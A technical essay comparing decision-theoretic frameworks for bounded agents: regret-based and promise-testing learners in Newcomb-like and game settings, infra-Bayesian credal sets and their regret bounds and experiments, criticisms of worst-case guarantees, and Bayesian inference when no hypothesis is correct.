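The proof uses the argument about the safe hypothesis. The result gives the agent some protection against Dutch books, because an agent that can always choose a guaranteed payoff will do at least that well on average in the limit, though it may lose money for a long time first.

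The result about pi also holds for any option whose payoffs look random in the sense used for logical inductors, with means $\mu_t$ that may vary from day to day. If an efficient program can compute the means, the agent earns at least the average of $\mu_t$ in the long run. The payoffs must look random even on the days the agent selects for its tests. If the agent somehow tested the modest hypothesis only when the digit was 0, the hypothesis would break every promise.

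For truly random payoffs, the same guarantee holds with probability 1. When the options are lotteries whose means are easy to compute, the agent therefore learns to maximize expected reward, even though probabilities are not part of the criterion. Expected utility follows here from testing promises, whereas Savage derived it from consistency among preferences.

### Being predicted

A more serious test for any theory of choice is an environment that predicts the agent. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simplest case, a safe option gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and therefore prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A BRIA avoids this contradiction. It learns to take the safe option on nearly all days because the risky option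 gives no reward whenever the agent takes it.

The agent's regret is still 1/2 on each of those days, because the risky option would have yielded 1 if the agent could have taken it without changing the prediction. As before, only a learner that randomizes, such as EXP4 (a version of EXP3 for expert advice), can keep regret low, and only if the environment cannot predict its random numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues think rationality should not depend on this assumption.

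Their stronger objection is that low regret can require low rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays $1/4 + p/2$, and option B always pays $p/4$ more. The expected reward and the regret are

$$\frac14 + \frac p2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25. One that always takes B earns only 0.25 but has no regret, so a regret minimizer has to learn to take B. A BRIA whose choices the environment predicts correctly learns to take A, because a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.75 always keeps its promise.

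This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. BRIAs generally take one box, following evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Someone who favours taking both boxes will not accept the example as an objection to regret minimization, though it's hard to see why an agent should give up two thirds of its reward to avoid regret.

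Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box pays 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and taking both boxes always adds 5. A learner that nearly always takes one box gets about 15 when it occasionally takes both, because the prediction depends only on its probabilities. It therefore shifts towards taking both, which earns only 5 once the predictor expects it. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is best given that the agent follows that policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes this result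 as a reason to evaluate whole policies rather than single actions.

The difference between the two kinds of learner depends partly on what the predictor can foresee. A predictor that can run a BRIA's auction knows when the agent is about to test taking both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. If random numbers hidden from the predictor determined when the tests happened, taking both boxes would look just as good to the BRIA as it does to Bell and colleagues' learner. Real cases probably fall in between. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days and finds that careful driving is better. Once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of the cars more often, which the experiment could not have revealed.

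### Games between such agents

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each receive 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees a player at least 0.3, and no single action guarantees more.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", a result showing that many outcomes are possible in a game. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, there are two BRIAs whose long-run frequencies of play come arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, every BRIA whose set of hypotheses includes at least the simplest ones earns its guaranteed amount on average. Ordinary folk theorems rely on players who cooperate for fear of future punishment, but BRIAs care only about the current round.

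The two agents can, for example, cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate their reward at 0.5. They earn at least 0.63 on average, so they do not overestimate. In the other rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. These hypotheses earn at most 0.3, so each test lowers the tested hypothesis's record by at least 0.2, and the agent can reject them forever.

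This construction does not test hypotheses fairly. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 might keep its promise in a round when the other player cooperates, but the agent never tests it in such a round. The theorem therefore proves that the criterion permits cooperation, but gives little reason to expect it. Two exact copies would learn to cooperate, because whenever one defects the other does too. But Oesterheld told Filan that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were too simple to coordinate with each other. Even a detail that only one agent sees, such as a pixel in its camera image, could help a hypothesis recommend defecting when the other agent cooperates. Oesterheld was still unsure whether cooperation could arise naturally between agents that are not close copies.

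Bayesian players have a different guarantee, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. In an infinitely repeated game, the players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone, if each gives the other's actual policy positive prior probability. That condition is hard to meet when both players are modelling each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of policies large enough to meet it, but shows that Bayes-optimal agents may still never learn to act optimally if the environment is also unknown. Agents that use Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium. A BRIA's hypotheses don't need to include a correct model of its opponent, since they only have to recommend actions and predict the rewards.

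### The price of testing

Oesterheld explains that decisions are harder to learn than beliefs because one can check a forecast without acting on it, but someone who ignores advice to exercise more will never learn whether it was good. A logical inductor can give an untried trader a tiny stake that barely moves the prices. A BRIA must carry out a hypothesis's whole recommendation, however bad, and do so infinitely often if the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects. These tests are tolerable in the theory because each choice can lose at most one day's reward.

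A BRIA's choices also never fully settle. If it had to name a price each day for a ticket on a fair coin flip, it would name the right price on nearly all days but still name every other available price infinitely often. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could give BRIAs the coherence of logical inductors. A hypothesis can at least specialize, as a trader does, by promising nothing on problems outside its specialty.

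The guarantees hold only in the limit, and the wait can be very long. With the allowance $1/(t\,i^2)$, the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about $5 \times 10^{22}$ days to save 0.5 if it wins no auctions before then. Replacing $t$ with $\sqrt t$ shortens this to about 800 days but raises the bound on total overestimation over 10,000 days from 16 to about 327. Larger allowances let the agent find good hypotheses sooner but also make it follow more bad ones.

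Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could explain how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Stuart Russell and others have proposed a different standard, called bounded optimality, in which an agent should run the best program available for its hardware. This standard applies to finite tasks, but the designer must still find that program, which is generally hard.

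To plan ahead, a BRIA could hold auctions for discounted future reward and pay each winner gradually as the rewards arrive. Oesterheld thinks this would probably work but has not analyzed it in detail. A hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan might lose a later auction, so it would have to lower its bid to allow for a worse hypothesis taking over halfway.

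## Infra-Bayesianism: sets of probabilities and the worst case

A BRIA's hypotheses do not have to model the environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, keeps the Bayesian idea that hypotheses describe the world, but allows a hypothesis to describe only part of it. The agent plans for the worst case in whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

In a 2021 interview, Kosoy gave Filan the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits may be impossible to compute. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the bits, but a partial hypothesis can include the rule for the even bits and leave the odd ones open.

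### Credal sets and the decision rule

A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions, with no weights on its members. If the only outcomes are rain and dry weather, a credal set is an interval of probabilities of rain, such as 0.3 to 0.45. "Closed" means that the set includes its edges, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) explains that both properties can be assumed without loss of generality, because adding the edges and mixtures to a set never changes the worst expected reward of an action.

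An agent with credal set $\kappa$ chooses the action $a$ that achieves

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\nu \in \kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}[r(a,b)],$$

where $b$ is the state of the world and $r$ is the reward. For the village fair, the payoffs were 10 if dry and 2 if it rains outdoors, and 5 and 4 indoors. Rain lowers both payoffs, so the worst member of the set is always the one with the highest chance of rain.

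| Chance of rain | Outdoors, worst case | Indoors, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.45 | 6.4 | 4.55 | Outdoors |
| Between 0.3 and 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | Indoors |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 2 | 4 | Indoors |

With a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. With the set of all distributions, it is the maximin rule.

Economists and statisticians used such sets long before Kosoy and Appel, under the name "imprecise probability". One motive was the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. For each urn, people usually put the same value on a ticket that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and a ticket that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, but they value both tickets less for the second urn. No prior can explain this, because a Bayesian's values for the red and black tickets must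 add to $100 for each urn. If the credal set for the second urn contains all chances of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each ticket has a worst-case expected value of $40. An agent with this set would buy a ticket only for less than $40 and sell one only for more than $60. It avoids the usual Dutch books because there is no price at which it would both buy and sell.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also have a prior over partial hypotheses. If hypothesis $H_i$ is a set of possible environments with prior weight $w_i$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

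$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu\in H_i} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\text{total reward}].$$

The agent averages over hypotheses but assumes the worst case within each one. An agent that conditions each distribution in a credal set separately can abandon its earlier plans, so Kosoy and Appel use a more general kind of set and a different updating rule, discussed below.

Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the members of each set too. Kosoy answered that an average is still a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Since the agent can only work with distributions it can compute, it would be certain that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief".

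A Bayesian with a false belief of this kind can still learn the rule for the even bits. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. The theorem implies that Solomonoff's mixture eventually predicts every even-numbered 0 with near certainty, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. When Matolcsi wrote, it was still an open question whether the mixture also learns the right probabilities when the even bits are random. An infra-Bayesian can put the rule directly into a hypothesis, so showing that it can learn the rule doesn't require a difficult theorem.

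### A bettor whose questioner can predict the bets

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the decision rule with a bet. There are two yes-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. A questioner named Omega, who can predict the true answers and how the bettor would reply, chooses which question to ask. The bettor can then bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

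Bob is a Bayesian who gives each answer a probability of one half and assumes that his bet has no influence on the truth. He therefore expects to gain

$$0.5 \times 1.10 - 0.5 \times 1.00 = 0.05$$

dollars per bet. But Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega can ask a question that he gets wrong, so his actual average is

$$0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1.00 = -0.475.$$

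Over 100 bets, Bob expects to win $5 but loses $47.50 on average. Changing his view of how Omega selects questions doesn't help if the new view is also a single distribution that doesn't depend on his bet. Whichever question he hears, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half under that distribution, so at least one bet seems to him to be worth five cents or more.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Suppose she plans to bet on yes whichever question Omega asks. Under one distribution in the set, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, so she expects to lose 47.5 cents. Every other definite plan that includes a bet also has a negative expected value in its worst case. Declining is worth zero under every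 distribution in the set, so she declines.

Gelb calls Bob's losses a Dutch book, but unlike in the classical kind, they are not guaranteed, since Bob wins a quarter of his bets. The example also requires Omega to predict everything the bettor does. If Ingrid could choose her bet by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, she would be right half the time on either question. She would gain five cents on average under every distribution in her set, so she should bet. Kosoy notes that with credal sets, a random choice can have a strictly better worst case than any definite choice. Bob could also use the coin, but his beliefs give him no reason to.

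A Bayesian would naturally reply that Bob should include Omega's behavior in his model. Gelb responds that Bob would then have to drop the assumption that his bet doesn't influence the answer, and so accept an odd causal structure. This seems too harsh. Omega predicts Bob's plan and picks the question to suit it, and a Bayesian who evaluates whole plans can represent that without believing that bets change facts. Bob also doesn't have to understand Omega to stop betting. Suppose he assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that he wins only a quarter of his bets, and 99% to the hypothesis that he wins half. He will stop once the first hypothesis reaches about 9.5%. With a typical record, this takes about 18 bets and costs him about $8.50.

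The reply is weaker when the dependence is harder to describe. If Omega let Bob win for a year before turning on him, the hypothesis of a constant winning rate would fail, and Bob would need another hypothesis for that pattern. Gelb argues that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. Ingrid doesn't need such a model, because her credal set covers all of Omega's strategies at once.

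A reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes identify a rule without being able to calculate what it predicts. Suppose one rule labels every network with the size of its largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and another uses the largest group with no links. Both labels are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can tell the rules apart by asking for the label of a network in which all $n$ points are linked, which is $n$ under the first rule and 1 under the second. Kosoy replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

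If Omega in fact picks questions at random, Ingrid gains nothing because of her caution, while Bob gains five cents per bet. Her prior could also include a narrower hypothesis under which the choice of question doesn't depend on the answers, but she would accept a single bet only if this hypothesis had a weight of more than about 90%.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

Kosoy first used partial hypotheses to make forecasts, not decisions. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. A model is true if it contains the distribution that generates the observations, so several models can be true at once. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list.

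Suppose, for example, that bits arrive in pairs and the second bit of each pair copies the first. If this rule is on the list, the forecaster's probability that the two bits match tends to 1, no matter how the first bits are generated. This is also true for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead.

The forecasts are prices in a market of gamblers, much as in logical induction. For example, a gambler might trust an incomplete model in which the chance of rain varies from day to day but always lies between 0.3 and 0.45. If the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is $0.60, the gambler sells the ticket, because the expected profit is at least $0.15 under every distribution in the set. If the price is $0.40, neither buying nor selling guarantees a positive expected profit, so the gambler stays out.

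Whenever a forecast lies outside a convex set of distributions, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees a bet that is fair under the forecast but has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. The market's prices limit each gambler's winnings, as in a logical inductor, so the forecasts cannot stay away from a true model forever.

This guarantee is weaker in one respect than Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging of opinions, which covers all events in the infinite future. Kosoy's forecaster gives less weight to the distant future, and its designer has to choose in advance how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable. But the forecaster doesn't need a complete true hypothesis, and the rest of the environment may even react to the forecasts. Kosoy does not analyze how much computing time the method needs.

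An incomplete model can also describe a single feature of each observation, such as requiring only that the next number is odd. Another model gives each of three possible sensor readings a probability of at least 0.1. This fits any process seen through a sensor that has a 30% chance of showing a random reading instead of the real one.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis $H$ assigns a credal set $H(a)$ to each action $a$. In every round the learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution from $H(a)$, and chance draws an outcome $o$ from it. The adversary can choose differently in each round and take the whole history into account. The maximin value of the hypothesis is the highest expected reward per round that the learner could guarantee if it knew $H$:

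$$V_H = \max_a\ \min_{\mu \in H(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)].$$

The regret relative to $H$ compares this guarantee with what the learner earns in the worst environment $\theta$ that is consistent with $H$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(H) = T\,V_H - \min_{\theta \text{ consistent with } H}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big].$$

The learner doesn't know which hypotheses are true, so it needs low regret relative to all of them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that such a learner must do nearly as well as the best guarantee among the true hypotheses. If one true hypothesis guarantees that some action pays at least 0.2 on average, and another guarantees that a different action pays at least 0.6, the learner must earn nearly 0.6 on average. A vague true hypothesis therefore does no harm if a more informative one is also true.

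Kosoy acknowledges that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual comparison with the best fixed action in hindsight. If an action guarantees a reward of at least 0.4 but actually yields 0.8, a learner that gets 0.4 from something else has no regret relative to that guarantee. Appel and Kosoy accept the weaker benchmark because, when each round is an episode of several steps, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the episode's length.

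With only a few actions, ordinary regret minimization is enough. EXP3 earns nearly as much as the best fixed action, and that action earns at least the maximin value on average. Kosoy's thesis deals with large or infinite sets of actions, for which EXP3's bound is useless. In one example, a city tries to reduce waiting at red lights by setting the length of its red and green lights every day. Residents drive to the beach on one road or to the cinema on another. The average total number of these trips is stable but unknown, while the split between the two roads is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. Traffic on a third road, which crosses the other two, also has a stable but unknown average. The city can treat the two averages as the hypothesis to learn, and the split as the adversary's choice.

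Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results rule out a substantial part of the set. This combines optimism about which hypothesis is true with pessimism about whatever it leaves open. Over $N$ rounds, regret grows as $\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors and a coefficient that depends on the geometry of the hypotheses. If a definite gap separates hypotheses with different best actions, regret grows only logarithmically.

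These bounds require every hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly. Hypotheses that only constrain averages by inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one family of such problems with $D$ dimensions, Kosoy proves that any learner's regret can be of order $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $N^{0.9}$ for $D = 21$. This is awkward for the theory, because "the chance is at most 30%" is a natural partial hypothesis.

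Appel and Kosoy's later paper covers more general problems and extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner can still incur under hypotheses that its actions barely distinguish from its current estimate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount of disagreement the learner cannot yet detect. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the learner's total estimation errors grow slowly enough, regret grows more slowly than $T$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no learner can keep regret below order $T^q$ for any $q < 1$.

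The learner's estimates again come from a betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis. There is also a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an action that really pays 0.8, while the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has no reason to object, but the pessimist gains. For $|\mathcal H|$ hypotheses, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error relative to a true one is at most

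$$\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 12.2, however long the learner runs. Appel and Kosoy note that Bayesian updating has a similar bound when the prior contains the true environment. The total overestimation of rewards grows as $\sqrt T$ and is at most about 470 over 10,000 rounds.

For learning over $T$ episodes with a finite number of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth of regret from the earlier $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match it, a very important question for a theory of bounded agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) makes the question precise by defining a learner as efficient if its running time is polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem,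 and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$.

### Experiments against Bayesian learners

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working infra-Bayesian learner, built for small problems in which the state doesn't change. When the agent has only one distribution per hypothesis and an ordinary prior, its choices and regret exactly match those of a Bayesian agent.

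In one experiment, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret compared with the better machine is at most 0.3 per round. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain that each probability is at a particular end of its range. Some of these priors favour the first machine, and the regret from playing it can reach 0.5 per round. According to the paper, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second machine. The experiment therefore shows that a bad prior can lead to high regret, which Bayesians already accept. The infra-Bayesian also never switches, even if the first machine pays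 more for a long time, because its only hypothesis allows the pattern to reverse.

In another experiment, the agent has to learn which of two machines pays more. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, each play of the better-paying machine also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian has an ordinary prior over which machine pays more but assumes the worst case about whether the world is safe or risky, while the Bayesian has a prior over both. The table gives the median regret and the proportion of runs with a loss of 1,000.

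| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with the large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling barely helps the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret is still 595.2. The infra-Bayesian is much safer than that agent in risky worlds, but in safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times that of the well-informed Bayesian. A regret of 39.6 in a safe world means that the infra-Bayesian chose the worse machine 99 times.

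The Bayesian's failure depends on an extreme prior. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of the large loss on each play, which is an average loss of 10 per play, compared with the better machine's gain of 0.4. A Bayesian that knew which machine paid more would therefore avoid that machine if it assigned a risky world a probability above 4%, so an agent with an even prior would be cautious too.

The same agent also faced Newcomb's problem, with either $10 or nothing in the closed box and $1 in the other. The agent knew the predictor's accuracy and took the closed box alone when that accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. Since it knew all the relevant facts from the start, the experiment tested its decision rule and not its learning.

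### Matolcsi's criticism

Matolcsi considers the general performance guarantees "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. An agent with low regret relative to every hypothesis can still behave strangely in worlds that turn out better than the worst case.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point on any day a bad event happens, and another 0.4 on any day it touches a hot stove. Nothing the agent does affects the bad events, so it should never touch the stove. Each of its hypotheses gives only a range for the daily chance of a bad event. One foolish policy is to touch the stove every day for as long as bad and good days alternate perfectly, and never again after the pattern breaks.

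This policy has low regret relative to every hypothesis. If the highest possible chance of a bad event is below 1, a long alternating pattern is extremely unlikely, so the policy soon stops touching the stove. If the highest chance is 1, an adversary could produce the pattern, and the agent would lose an average of $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$ per day. But the adversary could also make every day bad, losing the agent 1 per day, which even the best policy cannot prevent. The worst case is therefore no worse for the foolish policy than for a sensible one. If bad and good days alternate, the agent burns its hand every day and still meets its guarantee.

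Adding the hypothesis that every other day is good removes this failure. Under this hypothesis a sensible agent never loses more than 0.5 per day on average, so a loss of 0.9 counts as regret. A hypothesis can also help when it describes only part of the pattern. Suppose a day is bad exactly when its number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. About 60.8% of days are then bad. The partial hypothesis that all days whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 are good allows at most 66.7% of days to be bad. A policy that touched the stove whenever it saw the square-free pattern would lose 1.008 per day, well above 0.667, so low regret rules it out. Low regret gives no such guarantee for a classical learner whose hypotheses are complete models with finitely many states, because none of those models generates the square-free pattern.

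Matolcsi sees this as the main hope for the theory, but doubts that a realistic agent can have enough hypotheses to explain all its good luck. One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that events unrelated to the stove cause an average loss of at most $x$ per day. Each must specify the period of the average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad days will eventually refute the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of its life testing the hypothesis, and a general guarantee of learning is no longer possible.

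Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove to explore, just as early chemists did things that must have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already learned that the stove burns, and that good weather should not undo the lesson. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound allows the behavior, but argued that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She then proposed the stricter requirement that the agent converge to a policy that is still best when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She soon withdrew it, because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing a best policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be entitled to stop testing the stove. The objection to the guarantee therefore stands, even if sensible algorithms avoid the problem in practice.

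Another common objection is that the agent is too pessimistic to do anything, since in the worst case it might have a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answers that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly. In her view, the agent is pessimistic only about what it can never learn.

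This answer works if the designer correctly chooses which uncertainties to average over and which to treat as a worst case. A designer who doesn't know what probability to give to risky worlds can avoid choosing a number, but must still make that choice. In the experiment with risky worlds, the agent could have learned a lot about whether its world was safe, but its designers put that question in the credal set instead of the prior, which led to high regret in safe worlds.

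### A synthesis of Bayesian and frequentist ideas

Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a synthesis of the two traditions. Frequentists define a probability as the limit of a frequency, so the probability is undefined when the frequency never settles. If the share of rainy days swung between 0.3 and 0.6 forever, Kosoy would replace the missing limit with the interval from 0.3 to 0.6. The theory also has frequentist guarantees, since its regret bounds apply to each hypothesis separately and don't depend on the prior.

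The theory takes priors, a form of updating, and a single score for each policy from the Bayesian approach. This score doesn't depend on how one divides the prior into hypotheses, whereas regret does. Suppose $10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent can open only one. If "left" and "right" are separate hypotheses, opening the left box has a regret of either $0 or $10, averaging $5. If a single hypothesis gives each box an even chance, the best possible expected payoff is $5, so opening the left box has zero regret. Its expected payoff is $5 in both cases. Because this score always exists, Kosoy can define an optimal policy even for a prior that includes traps, where no learner can have low regret relative to every hypothesis.

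## When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A bounded agent will usually lack a correct hypothesis about its world, so it matters which of each theory's guarantees still hold in that case. We can compare the theories using an example with two coins, where we can calculate the losses.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. It starts with even odds, and if $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the odds on the second hypothesis are $2^d$. With probability 1, $d$ reaches every integer infinitely often. After 10,000 flips, $d$ is on average about 80 away from zero, and a gap of 80 gives odds of about $10^{24}$ to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis. At some later time the agent will be just as confident in the other, and a patient bookmaker could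 exploit these endless swings.

Either hypothesis, used alone, has an average logarithmic loss per flip of

$$\tfrac12 \ln 3 + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac32 \approx 0.752.$$

A forecaster who always says 1/2 loses $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The difference is 0.059 nats per flip, where a nat is the unit of logarithmic loss. The agent averages the two hypotheses, and its regret relative to whichever has done better so far is

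$$\ln 2 - \ln\!\big(1 + 2^{-|d|}\big),$$

which never exceeds $\ln 2$. After 10,000 flips the agent has typically lost about 560 nats more than the forecaster who says 1/2, but at most 0.69 more than its better hypothesis. A regret minimizer with the same two experts aims for the same guarantee, so changing the standard does not correct the error.

Both approaches can correct this error by adding the forecasts in between. A uniform prior over all constant forecasts is enough. Kosoy's forecaster would need an incomplete model that puts the chance close to 1/2. A logical inductor needs a trader who buys tickets on heads when they cost less than 50 cents and sells them when they cost more. While the agent is nearly sure that the chance is 1/3, this trader pays about 33 cents for tickets worth 50 cents on average. The inductor's list of traders already includes this one, but running the whole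 list is impractical.

### Runs that double in length

Enlarging the prior to include all constant forecasts does not help with a coin described in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. An agent with a uniform prior over constant chances uses Laplace's rule, which forecasts heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ flips. If single heads and tails alternated, this forecast would converge to 1/2, a tolerable approximation. With doubling runs, it keeps swinging between about 2/3 at the end of each run of heads and about 1/3 at the end of each run of tails. Each new run therefore begins with a forecast of only about 1/3 for the outcome that will be repeated, and the forecast takes about a third of the run to return to 1/2.

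Fourteen runs contain 16,383 flips. Over these, Laplace's rule loses about 10,430 nats, or 0.64 per flip, hardly better than the 0.69 from always forecasting 1/2. Even so, its regret against the best constant forecast is below 10 nats. An expert that forecasts 1/2 for the first flip and then gives a 99% chance that each flip repeats the last one would lose only about 225 nats. If the agent gives this expert half of its prior, the agent will lose at most $\ln 2$ nats more than the expert.

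A trader could exploit the pattern by buying one ticket each day on a repeat of the last outcome. At Laplace's prices, the trader loses about 67 cents whenever a run ends, but this happens only 13 times in the first 14 runs. On average it gains about 46 cents per flip. Its net loss never exceeds a dollar and its winnings grow without limit, so Laplace's rule fails the logical induction criterion. A trader who has worked out that the runs double can also bet on the changes. If the deductive process reports every flip, a logical inductor must therefore eventually price each day's actual outcome near one dollar. The criterion doesn't limit how long this takes, whereas the Bayesian who thought of the "repeat" expert has a definite bound.

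Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong for a Bayesian when realizability fails. The posterior may oscillate forever, forecasts may be uncalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure may be badly wrong. Only the bound on predictive loss relative to each hypothesis still holds.

### A good hypothesis that the posterior abandons

In both coin examples, none of the agent's hypotheses was good. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated a case where the prior gives a good hypothesis substantial weight, but the posterior still moves away from it.

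The task is to predict a number $y$ from a number $x$. Each data point depends on a fair coin flip. If it lands heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ is pure noise around zero. If it lands tails, both numbers are exactly zero. The best prediction of $y is therefore always zero. The Bayesian considers polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. That assumption is false, but the flat line at zero is one of the curves considered. After 100 points, the Bayesian's average curve still bends to follow the noise and predicts poorly. As the data accumulate, the posterior shifts towards increasingly complicated models. The Bayesian predicts very well when trained only on the noisy points, so the poor predictions come from including the points at exactly zero, which look easiest to predict.

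Averaging explains the failure. A mixture of many curves can be narrow at $x=0$ and spread out elsewhere, so it matches the uneven noise better than any single curve with constant noise. The mixture can therefore have a much lower logarithmic loss than the best single hypothesis, which satisfies the Bayesian regret bound by a wide margin even as the squared error of the predictions gets worse.

Grünwald and van Ommen address the problem by lowering the learning rate $\eta$ of generalized Bayes. Their Safe Bayes method replays the data in order for several values of $\eta$. In the version used for this example, it scores each value by the average logarithmic loss that a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior incurs on the next data point. Because each hypothesis is scored alone, a posterior that predicts well only as a mixture is penalized. Here Safe Bayes chose $\eta \approx 0.4$ and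 predicted well. Treating $\eta$ as another unknown with its own prior did not solve the problem.

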